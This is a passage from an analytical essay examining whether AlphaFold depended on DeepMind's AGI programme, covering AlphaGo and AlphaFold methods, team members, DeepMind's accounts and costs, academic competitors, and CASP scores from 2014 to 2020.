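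In Hassabis's plan, though, work on AGI never stops. He said that the narrow systems would "maybe" use the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI. If those algorithms are important to the tools, a ban on AGI research would make the tools worse or delay them. If they are not, any developer could have built the tools, and the slow AGI effort is a separate project. Hassabis's "maybe" leaves open how important the algorithms are, which is the question the two sides most need answered.

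For the first decade or so, Hassabis's plan and Aguirre's might look much the same, with many specialised tools and no AGI. But Aguirre would keep AGI off limits until somebody could guarantee its safety, however long that took, while Hassabis aims to reach it on a rough timetable.

AlphaFold came out of something close to the arrangement Hassabis describes, in which a lab pursuing AGI had time to build a narrow scientific tool along the way. It is better evidence for that arrangement than for a tool-only regime or for the present race. But the arrangement was fragile. Hassabis told Abram that researchers had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers (a type of neural network invented at Google) with some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough. OpenAI scaled the technology up and released it, and the labs ended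 up in what he called a "ferocious commercial pressure race", along with rivalry between the United States and China.

He also sees benefits in the faster course. Progress is quicker, including on the good uses. The public can try systems that are perhaps only three to six months behind those in the labs, so society can get used to AI gradually instead of encountering AGI all at once. Millions of users also find faults that internal testing would miss. That benefit would be hard to reproduce in a closed, CERN-like project, which is a safety argument against the slow route as well as a commercial one. However, it applies mainly to general systems like chatbots. DeepMind could check AlphaFold against measured structures before anyone outside the company used it.

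CERN is an imperfect model in another way. Physicists could cooperate for decades partly because no company stood to make a fortune by finding the Higgs boson first. A joint AGI project would need powerful companies and governments to give up a lead they think is very valuable.

Hassabis still favours a slower pace, at least in principle. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Hassabis said that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A month later he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he had predicted earlier in the year. In the same interview, which 澎湃新闻 summarises, he warned that laws written before people understand the technology will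 almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. Given these views, it is hard to see how his slower route could come about, because companies in the kind of race he describes are unlikely to give way to a joint project unless governments make them, and his own forecast leaves very little time to write the rules.

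## What AlphaFold took from game-playing AI: methods and people

Hassabis presents AlphaFold as a descendant of AlphaGo. If he is right, the narrow tool drew heavily on work that DeepMind did in pursuit of AGI. His claim is easier to check than most founders' stories, because DeepMind published how the programs work and who built them. The record supports him better on people than on methods. The protein team tried AlphaGo's most distinctive technique, made no progress with it, and switched to one that academic groups were already using.

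### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A computer trains it by gradient descent, which means measuring how far the output is from the desired one and nudging every number in the direction that shrinks the error.

The policy network took a board position and gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between skilled players on an internet Go server, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. This was supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. DeepMind then switched to reinforcement learning. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The new version beat the version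 trained only on human games more than 80% of the time.

The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game and labelled with that game's winner.

The search used both networks to explore a tree, in which the current position is the trunk and every possible move starts a branch. In simplified form, at each fork it followed the move with the highest value of

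Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the lines already explored through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. If P is 0.4, the bonus is 0.4c before the move is first tried and 0.04c after nine tries. AlphaGo therefore started with the moves the policy network rated most probable, then shifted towards those with the best results. At the end of each line, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough play-out to the end of the game. After many thousands of passes, it played the move it had explored most.

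### Foldit, a hackathon and a false start

In *Know when to fold ’em*, Kahn (2020) traces Hassabis's interest in proteins partly to Foldit, an online puzzle game from the University of Washington that he heard about in 2009 as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players with no knowledge of biology earn points by bending a protein into plausible shapes, and in several documented cases they have produced better structures than the algorithms of the time. If amateurs could do this by eye, they presumably had some intuition that a network could learn, much as AlphaGo had learned one from Go players.

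Kahn also quotes a conversation that a documentary crew filmed in Seoul on 13 March 2016, two days before the last game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis tells David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that DeepMind can solve protein folding. "I thought we could do that before, but now we definitely can do it," he says. This conversation is better evidence than his later recollections because nobody yet knew how the project would turn out. AlphaGo made him more confident, although he already had the idea.

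Another origin story has little to do with Go. According to TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of an interview, a small group of DeepMind staff spent a hackathon week searching Google for "grand challenges in biology" and found protein folding on the list. Their project later merged with the one inspired by AlphaGo. The summary gives no year for the hackathon. Kahn says that in 2016, shortly after the Go match, DeepMind set out to win CASP. Scientific American dates the start of development to 2018, which must be too late because Jumper joined the project in 2017.

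Kahn's history and the summary of Jumper's interview both describe an attempt by DeepMind to repeat AlphaGo. The team's first instinct was to use deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network), exactly as it had for Go. But AlphaGo had improved by playing itself, and protein folding has no opponent. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. Neither source mentions a prototype that played Foldit, and Kahn describes that game only as an inspiration.

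Jumper gave a related reason to Williams (2020) in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*, saying that a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with". The archive already holds the right answer for every protein used in training, so trial and error is a roundabout way to learn it. A Go program has to learn by playing because nobody can say for certain which move was best. TBPN Digest reports that Jumper called reinforcement learning and energy minimisation "wrong directions". The digest describes both as borrowed from AlphaGo, but protein scientists had been minimising energies for decades.

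### AlphaFold 1

The team turned to supervised learning. In *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe a program in which a neural network predicts distances and a separate procedure then fits a structure to them.

The network's input is the protein's sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins, mostly from other species. Each row is one protein, and matching amino acids share a column. The network uses this input to estimate how far apart each pair of amino acids is in the folded protein. For each pair, it divides the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 bins and gives each bin a probability. For a protein of 100 amino acids, the result is a 100-by-100 grid, which the network can process much as it would an image.

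It is a residual network with 220 blocks of layers. Such a network adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. This makes very deep networks much easier to train.

DeepMind then turned the probabilities into a score, or potential, for any proposed structure. The main part of the score is

V = − Σ log [ P(d given the sequence and alignment) / P(d given the length alone) ]

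where d is the distance between two amino acids in the proposed structure, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance that two amino acids are about 6 ångströms apart, when the chance for a typical protein of that length is 2%. A structure that puts them there changes its score by −log(0.40/0.02), or −3.0. Suppose the network gives 15 ångströms a chance of only 0.1%, against the same 2% background. A structure that puts them at that distance adds 3.0. Lower scores are better. Two smaller terms favour likely angles in the backbone and keep atoms from overlapping.

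To find a structure with a low score, AlphaFold 1 used gradient descent again, now on the protein's shape. The backbone has two main angles of rotation per amino acid. The program started from likely angles, calculated how a small change in each would affect the score, and adjusted them all together. It repeated this until the structure settled, after a few hundred steps. It then started again from other angles, often the best ones so far with some random noise added. At CASP in 2018, DeepMind made 5,000 of these runs for each protein chain.

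DeepMind adopted this method partway through the contest. It had started with fragment assembly, an established academic technique that builds a structure from short pieces and keeps the changes that improve its score.

The distance predictions mattered far more than the search method. Senior and colleagues measured this with the TM score, which rates how closely a predicted structure's overall shape matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the distance term lowered the average score from about 0.64 to 0.27. Restarting the search from the best structures so far, rather than from newly sampled angles, raised it only from 0.636 to 0.641.

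### AlphaFold 2

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls AlphaFold 2 "a completely different model". It is end-to-end, meaning that a single network predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequence and alignment. Training can therefore use errors in the final structure to correct every earlier step. In AlphaFold 1, the network learned only to predict distances and angles, and the quality of the final structure had no effect on its training.

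The first part of the network is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that works on two tables at once. One holds the alignment, and the other holds information the network has computed about each pair of amino acids. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* explains that earlier systems used the alignment to compute a map of pairs and then discarded the alignment. The Evoformer keeps the alignment and uses each table to refine the other.

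Most of this refinement uses attention. For each item in a table, an attention layer calculates how relevant the other items are and combines their information, weighted by relevance. A program translating "it" into French, for example, can give most of the weight to the noun that "it" stands for. Similarly, the Evoformer can update its information about an amino acid using information about a distant part of the chain that may lie next to that amino acid in the folded protein.

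DeepMind also built some geometry into the table of pairs. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. This makes the rule easy for the network to learn but doesn't strictly enforce it.

The second part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place. The module may break the chain on the way, so it can improve every region at once without dragging the rest of the protein along. Its attention takes account of where the pieces are in space, but produces the same result whichever way the whole protein is facing.

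AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back through the network, a step DeepMind calls recycling. The version that competed at CASP passed each protein through the 48 blocks four times. Jumper and colleagues report that recycling improves accuracy markedly with little extra training time.

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released by April 2018. The main training error measured how far the predicted atoms were from their true positions as seen from each amino acid in turn, which rewards getting local details right. The network also had to fill in entries that DeepMind had hidden in the alignment. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measured structures.

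AlphaFold's training on its own output works differently from AlphaGo's self-play, though it sounds a little like it. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss under the rules, so self-play produces new, reliable information about which moves work. AlphaFold had no such rules for checking its predictions, which could be wrong even when the model gave them high confidence. Jumper and colleagues compare their method to one from image recognition.

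### Whether AlphaFold 2 searches

Hassabis's recipe, in which a learned model guides a search, fits the three programs to different degrees.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | Experts' moves, then wins and losses in self-play | Measured distances and angles | Measured atom positions, plus hidden entries in the alignment |
| Search | Tree search over future moves | Gradient descent on the shape, with thousands of restarts | No separate search; repeated refinement inside the network |
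| Data | About 30 million positions from human games, plus self-play | About 29,000 protein domains (self-contained sections of proteins) | PDB structures, plus its own confident predictions |
| Built-in knowledge | Rules of Go and some hand-made features of the board | Alignments, co-evolution statistics, backbone geometry, a term against overlapping atoms | Alignments, similar known structures, triangle updates, rigid pieces in space |

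AlphaGo fits the recipe exactly. AlphaFold 1 fits it fairly well, since the network supplies a score and gradient descent adjusts the protein's shape to minimise it. AlphaFold 2 is much harder to fit, because it carries one structure forward through a fixed series of calculations, rather than generating alternatives, scoring them and going back when one turns out badly. DeepMind came closest to a search when it ran five trained networks on each protein and took the prediction with the highest confidence.

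Hassabis has some support from Jumper and colleagues, who trained extra modules to show the structure implied by each block of the Evoformer. For one difficult coronavirus protein, they write, the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure for many layers before settling. For an easier protein, it finds the final structure within the first few layers. This is a search in the loose sense of improving a guess step by step, which also describes how a pocket calculator works out a square root.

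In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis illustrated the recipe with finding the best move in Go and the best molecule in "chemical space". A drug designer could generate many candidate molecules and use AlphaFold's successors to judge how each would bind to a protein. The recipe describes that process well, but not how AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure. DeepMind's most accurate version also used the least search, which weakens the idea that AlphaGo supplied the method.

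Jumper claims a weaker link between AlphaFold and AlphaGo than Hassabis does. He told Williams that the two are "quite different", though one can trace some ideas between them. Both use deep networks to recognise patterns, for example. But AlphaGo's policy network borrowed its design from image-recognition networks, so this resemblance comes largely from that earlier work.

### Where the parts came from

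The most important biological idea in AlphaFold is co-evolution. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many related proteins, so a researcher can guess that they touch without seeing the structure.

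Biologists were studying such correlations by 1987, but simple correlations mislead because if amino acid A touches B and B touches C, A and C will also appear to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2009, researchers began using methods from statistical physics to separate direct links from indirect ones. Debora Marks and her colleagues used this approach in 2011 to compute whole three-dimensional structures from sequences. AlphaFold 1 took co-evolution statistics as an input. AlphaFold 2 works out the relationships from the alignment of related sequences, but it still needs that alignment, and its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

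Those sequences came largely from public databases. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, the AlphaFold 2 paper's only author from outside DeepMind, had helped develop the tools for grouping billions of sequences into families. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections that include DNA from soil and seawater, the average GDT score at CASP fell by 6.1 points.

Academics had also combined co-evolution with deep learning before DeepMind published anything on proteins. Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago used deep residual networks to predict which amino acids touch. AlphaFold 1 instead predicted the distances between them. Pushmeet Kohli told Kahn that this change was immediately obvious to DeepMind's deep-learning experts, and Kahn adds that Xu had independently proposed something similar. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction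 problem*, another review, lists three groups that made the change in time for CASP in 2018: DeepMind, Xu's group and the makers of a program named DMPfold. DMPfold came from the University College London laboratory of David Jones, who was also DeepMind's outside adviser on AlphaFold 1.

The end-to-end approach also had academic precedents. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard Medical School, published a network in 2019 that predicted three-dimensional structure directly from sequence information. Marks co-authored another paper that year on learning to fold proteins with a simulator that a network could train through. Jumper and colleagues cite both, but note that such methods were still less accurate than the older hand-built systems. DeepMind was the first to make the end-to-end approach outperform the alternatives.

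Much of AlphaFold's machine learning came from technology companies, although not from their work on AGI. Microsoft researchers developed residual networks for recognising images. Attention became prominent through machine translation, first at the University of Montreal and then at Google, where researchers built the transformer around it in 2017. Training the network to fill in hidden entries came from a Google language model. Training on confident predictions came from image recognition research that also involved Google. DeepMind and Google had the same parent company, but these Google teams worked separately from DeepMind, mostly on translation, language and images. Such research can contribute to work on AGI, as transformers later did, but it also had obvious uses in ordinary products.

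DeepMind's wider AI programme did contribute some of AlphaFold's methods and tools. Senior and colleagues cite WaveNet, a DeepMind program that generates speech, for the layers in AlphaFold 1's blocks. Both versions of AlphaFold used Sonnet, DeepMind's own library for building neural networks. But the reference lists of the two main papers, with 55 and 84 entries, include nothing on AlphaGo or reinforcement learning. If AlphaGo had supplied an important part of the method, there would probably be at least one citation. The references can't show whether AlphaGo's win in Seoul made people more ambitious.

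Perhaps the largest contribution came from methods DeepMind invented specifically for proteins, including the triangle updates, the structure module and the way of measuring error. TBPN Digest reports that AlphaFold 2 outperformed AlphaFold 1 even when trained on only 1% of the available data, which an outside group confirmed. So better use of the same data explains most of the improvement. Jumper attributed this to treating the problem as machine-learning research rather than applying existing methods to biology.

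A defender of general-AI labs can fairly say that DeepMind's staff had practised this kind of work on other problems. An advocate of tool-only development can reply that what they invented was useful because it was specific to proteins. AlphaFold's components don't show how much the practice mattered, so it helps to look at the people who built it.

### The people who built AlphaFold

Kahn describes the first team as about half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. "It's part of our philosophy that we start with generalists," Hassabis told him. By late 2020 the team had about 20 people. Jumper told Williams that only he and one other member had a "bio background", and that the rest were physicists and computer scientists. The other was probably Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who has a doctorate in computational biology from Oxford and prepared the tests of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

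Few of AlphaFold 1's builders had worked on AlphaGo. The AlphaFold 1 paper credits 11 people with designing and building the system, and only one of them, Laurent Sifre, was an author of the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Another, Karen Simonyan, worked on AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games. Three other AlphaGo authors, Silver, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, advised the project, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also helped manage it. Andrew Senior, who led the team, had worked on speech recognition, and he, Simonyan and Kavukcuoglu co-wrote the paper on WaveNet, DeepMind's speech generator. Judged by who worked on it, AlphaFold 1 drew at least as much on DeepMind's speech research as on its Go research.

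The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, only three of whom (Silver, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis) also co-wrote the original AlphaGo paper. Another, Oriol Vinyals, led DeepMind's work on the video game StarCraft II.

Some AlphaFold researchers also had links to AGI research outside Go. James Kirkpatrick, one of the five lead authors on AlphaFold 1, had been first author of a DeepMind paper on how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Alexander Pritzel, third on the AlphaFold 2 list, had worked on reinforcement learning for controlling simulated robots. Both topics are much closer to the goal of building a general learner than speech or translation is. Others brought different experience, such as Olaf Ronneberger, who had co-invented a widely used network for analysing biomedical images while at the University of Freiburg.

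So DeepMind's broader research programme supplied several important people, even though AlphaFold did not end up using AlphaGo's techniques. A tool-focused laboratory could have hired people with the same skills, but it would have had to persuade them to join, whereas DeepMind already employed them when it decided to work on proteins.

### John Jumper's route to the team

Jumper is the clearest case of expertise from outside the AGI programme. He went to Cambridge in 2007 to study theoretical physics and left his doctorate after a year. He said in the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem* that the only application of his group's work was to high-pressure hydrogen at the centre of Jupiter. He then applied for jobs in finance. The firm that hired him put him in its research laboratory, D. E. Shaw Research, where he simulated the movements of proteins. The laboratory built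 its own computer chips for these simulations.

When he later started a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at the University of Chicago, he no longer had those chips, so he turned to machine learning to make up for the missing computing power. He joked on DeepMind's podcast that he must be the first person to get into AI for that reason. UChicago News' *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago* describes his thesis as a program that used machine learning to simulate how proteins fold. This is a different problem from predicting their final shape, and his method still took roughly a week per protein, according to the Marshall Scholars' account. But he was already combining protein physics with machine learning before DeepMind hired him in 2017.

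Accounts differ on when Jumper took charge of the AlphaFold team. In a post announcing his move to Anthropic, quoted in The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, he thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the team "just six months after finishing my PhD", which would mean late 2017 or the first half of 2018. But the AlphaFold 1 paper names Senior as the team's leader, and Kahn says Jumper took over after the CASP results of December 2018, at least 11 months after he received his doctorate. Both accounts may be right if Jumper led part of the work earlier. Either way, Hassabis gave one of DeepMind's most important projects to a recent graduate from protein science rather than a veteran of AlphaGo.

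Jumper told Kahn that he had applied to DeepMind because of a rumour that it was interested in protein problems. The chance to work on proteins seems to have attracted him more than the plan to build AGI. Several colleagues who made the project possible had joined before DeepMind had a protein team, when it worked mainly on games and general learning systems.

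## Money, computing power and team organisation

DeepMind could move physicists and speech researchers onto proteins at short notice because Google was already paying them. From 2016 to 2020, while developing the first two versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind had no outside customers and lost more than £1.3 billion. Very few universities or charities could have survived losses that large. But most of the money went on other projects, and AlphaFold probably cost fairly little.

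### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind remained a British company after Google bought it, so it had to publish accounts. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) gives the figures for 2016, and Lanxon's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) gives those for 2017 and 2018. Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) covers 2019, and TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) covers 2020.

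| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.2 million | £123.5 million loss |
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million loss |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million loss |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |

The 2020 profit doesn't show that the research had begun to pay for itself, because DeepMind's only customers were other parts of Alphabet, which could pay whatever price it liked. A source told CNBC that the jump in revenue might be "creative accounting". Since Alphabet was both customer and owner, the best measure of what it spent is DeepMind's revenue plus its losses, which comes to about £2.6 billion over the five years. Some of that money bought useful work, such as software that cut the energy use of Google's data centres.

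Alphabet could easily afford DeepMind's losses, which in 2016 were less than 1% of Alphabet's profit. But the formal promise of support covered only a short period. At the end of 2018, DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, and a written assurance of funding for at least another year. Google waived a £1.1 billion loan in 2019. A DeepMind spokesperson told Thomson that the company had "laid the foundations" for its protein results that year.

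### What AlphaFold cost

The protein team grew from about six people to about 20, with about ten when DeepMind first competed, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018). That suggests roughly 50 person-years of work before the 2020 contest. DeepMind's staff costs in 2020 were £467 million for about 1,000 employees, or about £467,000 each. At that rate, the team would have cost around £23 million. Doubling this to allow for managers, advisers and engineers elsewhere in the company gives £47 million, less than 2% of what Alphabet spent on DeepMind.

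The final training run was cheaper still. DeepMind used 128 cores of TPU v3 chips, which Google designs for neural networks, for about 11 days. The main training took a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took four days. At Google's list price of about $1 per core-hour, this would have cost an outside customer about $34,000. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) gives a longer time of "a few weeks" on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI researchers use. Training AlphaFold 2 on its own predictions also required more than one run.

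None of these figures includes the experiments that failed. Jumper told Williams that DeepMind planned in six-month cycles, and that the team would spend the first three months of each trying a range of ideas without success. "Some despair would set in, every single time," he said, before something began to work. DeepMind hasn't published how much computing this took. If it took 100 times as much as the final run, it would have cost about $3.4 million at list price, which a large research grant could cover. If it took 1,000 times as much, it would have cost about as much as the staff.

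DeepMind also had enough computing power to enter the 2020 CASP contest with an inefficient program. AlQuraishi (2020) reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that it used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days on each protein, and calls this an "insane amount" for making predictions. By the time DeepMind released the code in 2021, one network needed about a minute on a single GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids. A poorer group would have had to make the program more efficient before the contest.

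Reproducing AlphaFold 2 cost much less than developing it. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the open-source project OpenFold retrained the model from the published recipe on 44 GPUs. On 90 protein domains from the 2022 round of CASP, OpenFold's version had an average GDT score of 73.8, against 74.6 for DeepMind's. The researchers still found it too expensive to train everything from scratch, so they reused DeepMind's network for one stage.

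### The public's share of the bill

By far the largest cost was determining the protein structures in the PDB, which DeepMind did not pay for. Kahn cites a University of Toronto estimate that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography costs about $120,000. At that price, the 170,000 or so structures in the PDB would have cost $20 billion, about six times what Alphabet spent on the whole of DeepMind from 2016 to 2020. This figure is rough, since costs vary widely and many entries are near-duplicates, but even a tenth of it would be far more than AlphaFold cost.

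Governments and charities paid for most of these structures. The American government also funded CASP. From 2000 to 2015, it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a programme to determine structures in bulk, which AlQuraishi says helped create the conditions for DeepMind's work. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Jumper (2024) thanks the CASP community, the PDB and experimental biologists alongside his colleagues.

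A tool-only company starting in 2016 would have needed to spend tens of millions of pounds to build AlphaFold, on top of billions in public investment.

### Why universities and drug companies fell behind

Many organisations could have found tens of millions of pounds. AlQuraishi, whose own program did badly in the 2018 competition, has written the best-known account of why none of them succeeded first. He called DeepMind's win "a serious indictment of academic science". About ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of academic groups, which had perhaps a few hundred researchers between them and had worked on the problem for decades.

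AlQuraishi first blamed secrecy. Academic groups guarded their discoveries until the CASP results came out, which happened only every two years. By 2018, Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict the distances between amino acids but used a simple program to turn them into structures. Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan had a much better program for building structures but gave it cruder predictions. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1.

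Academic labs also employed almost no well-paid software engineers. AlQuraishi guessed that half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network. He thought even the simple ideas depended on engineering, because DeepMind found them by quickly trying and discarding many complicated ones.

He was harsher about drug companies. They had far more to gain from protein structures than Alphabet did, and some had private collections that rivalled the PDB for certain protein families. Yet they spent almost nothing on general methods for predicting structure. He asked readers to imagine a drug company beating every technology company in an image-recognition contest, which he thought would be absurd.

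After the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi ranked the people on the team first among the reasons for DeepMind's success and its organisation second, ahead of its resources. Its researchers were experienced professionals with little administrative work, whereas students and postdocs leave a university lab every few years. They also shared the credit, with 18 joint first authors on the summary of AlphaFold 2 for CASP, which would not suit academics who need papers of their own to get a job. He called this way of working "fast and focused" and suggested that funders try it on other problems, such as some in climate science.

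There are good objections to parts of this argument. DeepMind was secretive too. AlQuraishi himself complained that its 2020 talk "barely resembled a methods talk", so its openness was limited to sharing within one team, which a university consortium could also have arranged. By his estimate, academics' improvement between the 2014 and 2016 contests was about as large as the one DeepMind brought in 2018, but it made few headlines. The slower academic system also has benefits that a contest doesn't measure. Universities train the people whom companies later hire, and AlQuraishi thought that ten years of work by many labs would have produced more ideas useful elsewhere than DeepMind's four years did.

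The drug companies may have made a sensible business decision. Most of the cost of a drug comes in later stages, when companies test whether it is safe and works, and AlQuraishi agreed in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 was unlikely to change drug discovery in the short term. But he argued that a serious basic research programme attracts talented people whose knowledge spreads through the company, and he thought this was DeepMind's real value to Google. If so, Google had a good reason to fund DeepMind whether or not DeepMind ever built AGI.

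None of the advantages AlQuraishi lists depends on wanting to build AGI. A government or a charity could hire engineers, free them from grant applications and give a team one problem to solve.

### Blue Gene and Anton

Two rich organisations had already put focused teams on proteins without aiming for AGI. In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build a supercomputer called Blue Gene, which would simulate how proteins fold. In 2008 Jumper's former employer, D. E. Shaw Research, completed Anton, the first of its purpose-built machines for such simulations. David Shaw, a computer scientist who had made a fortune from his hedge fund, paid for the laboratory and has not published its cost.

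Both used molecular dynamics, in which a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. On Anton, each step covered about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond took 400 billion steps. The main aim was to understand the path a protein takes as it folds, rather than just its final shape.

Blue Gene succeeded as a computing project. The first version became the world's fastest computer in 2004 and kept that position for more than three years. Its most famous customer was an American nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM's scientists used it to study proteins, including the light receptor in the eye, but it did not lead to a general way of predicting protein structures.

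Anton came much closer to its scientific goal. In 2010 Shaw's team published a one-millisecond simulation of a small protein, about 100 times longer than any before it. A year later the team's simulations showed 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids, folding by themselves into roughly the right shapes.

The laboratory then tried a task closer to AlphaFold's. In 2012 its researchers ran long simulations on rough models of 24 proteins from earlier CASP rounds to see whether the models would settle into the correct structures. Most drifted further away. The team concluded that the main problem was the formulas for the forces between atoms, so a faster computer would not have been enough.

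These projects are good evidence that money, computing power and a focused team were not enough to solve the problem. But they are a poor test of whether AlphaFold needed an AGI aim, because they lacked deep learning as well as that aim. IBM could hardly have used deep learning in 1999, when the PDB was less than a tenth of its 2020 size and the methods for extracting structure from related sequences did not exist. D. E. Shaw Research could have changed course by 2016, but it had spent more than a decade on physics and on chips designed for little else. DeepMind had the advantage of having specialised in learning from data. That differs from wanting to build AGI, although in DeepMind's case the AGI aim led to the specialisation.

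### Removing only the AGI aim

If Google had owned a lab in 2016 with DeepMind's budget, deep-learning researchers and protein team, but whose founders only wanted to use machine learning for science, AlphaFold's hardware, staffing and organisation could have been the same. Hassabis has described DeepMind in similar terms. In the telephone interview in Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he said he had taken inspiration from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and wanted to bring together experts from many fields and give them enough computing power. Bell Labs produced the transistor and information theory without a goal as grand as AGI, although AT&T's telephone monopoly funded its work.

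It is unclear whether a lab devoted only to biology would have attracted the money and staff it needed. In its first years DeepMind had no product and a ten-year plan to build an AI agent with the thinking power of a rodent. Few investors wanted that, but those who did were attracted by the ambition. Peter Thiel's firm put in more than $2 million in early 2011. Elon Musk, who invested about $8 million in 2013, said he did so to keep an eye on the progress of AI, a reason that would not apply to a biology company. Early recruits remember the founders asking whether they wanted to "build brains".

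By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, deep learning had become commercially valuable whether or not it led to AGI. The year before, Google had paid about $44 million for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose network had won an image-recognition contest. Google had also started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, without the aim of building AGI. So the AGI aim probably mattered a great deal to DeepMind's survival before 2014, but by 2016 a lab could have raised the money and hired the staff without it.

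Google Brain is also the closest comparison. It had the same owner, the same chips and some of the world's best deep-learning researchers, but it did not take on protein structure prediction as DeepMind did. This is some evidence that something particular to DeepMind mattered. The simplest candidate is Hassabis, who had long been interested in protein folding and had the authority to give it a team. His belief in AGI may have made him bolder, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of his interest in protein folding.

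Scientific prestige was clearly part of Hassabis's motivation. People who knew of the effort say he told staff to look for problems big enough that solving them could win a Nobel Prize, though Google denies that a Nobel was ever an end in itself. At about the same time, DeepMind had more than 20 researchers and engineers working on financial trading. Former employees say their system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis's attention was elsewhere and the project fizzled out. A lab run for profit might well have kept the trading project and dropped the protein work, but a lab run for the love of science would probably have made the same choice as DeepMind.

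A focused non-profit is the other possibility. Donors sometimes give enough for a project of AlphaFold's size. In 2019 a group of philanthropists pledged $45 million over five years to David Baker's institute at the University of Washington to design new proteins. Pay would have been the difficulty. According to Williams, DeepMind had a reputation for starting new PhDs on £250,000 a year, several times what a British university pays them.

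OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, shows that a mission can make up for some of the difference in pay. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million in 2016 and said he had turned down offers several times as large. But OpenAI's mission was to build AGI, and it had wealthy backers who could fund that salary. A protein institute would have had to attract people with the chance to work on proteins. That might have been enough for Jumper, who came to do that work, but perhaps not for colleagues who had come to build general AI.

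## How soon other groups would have solved the problem

Even if only DeepMind could have produced AlphaFold 2 in 2020, another group might have produced something similar a few years later. In that case, DeepMind deserves credit for making accurate protein structure prediction available those few years earlier, rather than for all its benefits. The CASP results are good evidence of how far other groups had got by 2020. Later results are much weaker evidence of what those groups would have achieved without DeepMind, because by then they knew what DeepMind had done.

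### Scores from 2014 to 2020

The most useful comparison is on hard targets, which are proteins with no obvious relative of known structure for a program to copy. These are approximate average GDT scores on them:

| Round | Best group | Best outside DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Low 20s | Same (DeepMind had not entered) |
| 2016 | About 40 | Same (DeepMind had not entered) |
| 2018 | About 58 | About 50 |
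| 2020 | 84.6 | 66.5, taking the best rival prediction for each target |

A score of about 50 usually means that a prediction has the right overall fold, and above 80 most of the details are right too.

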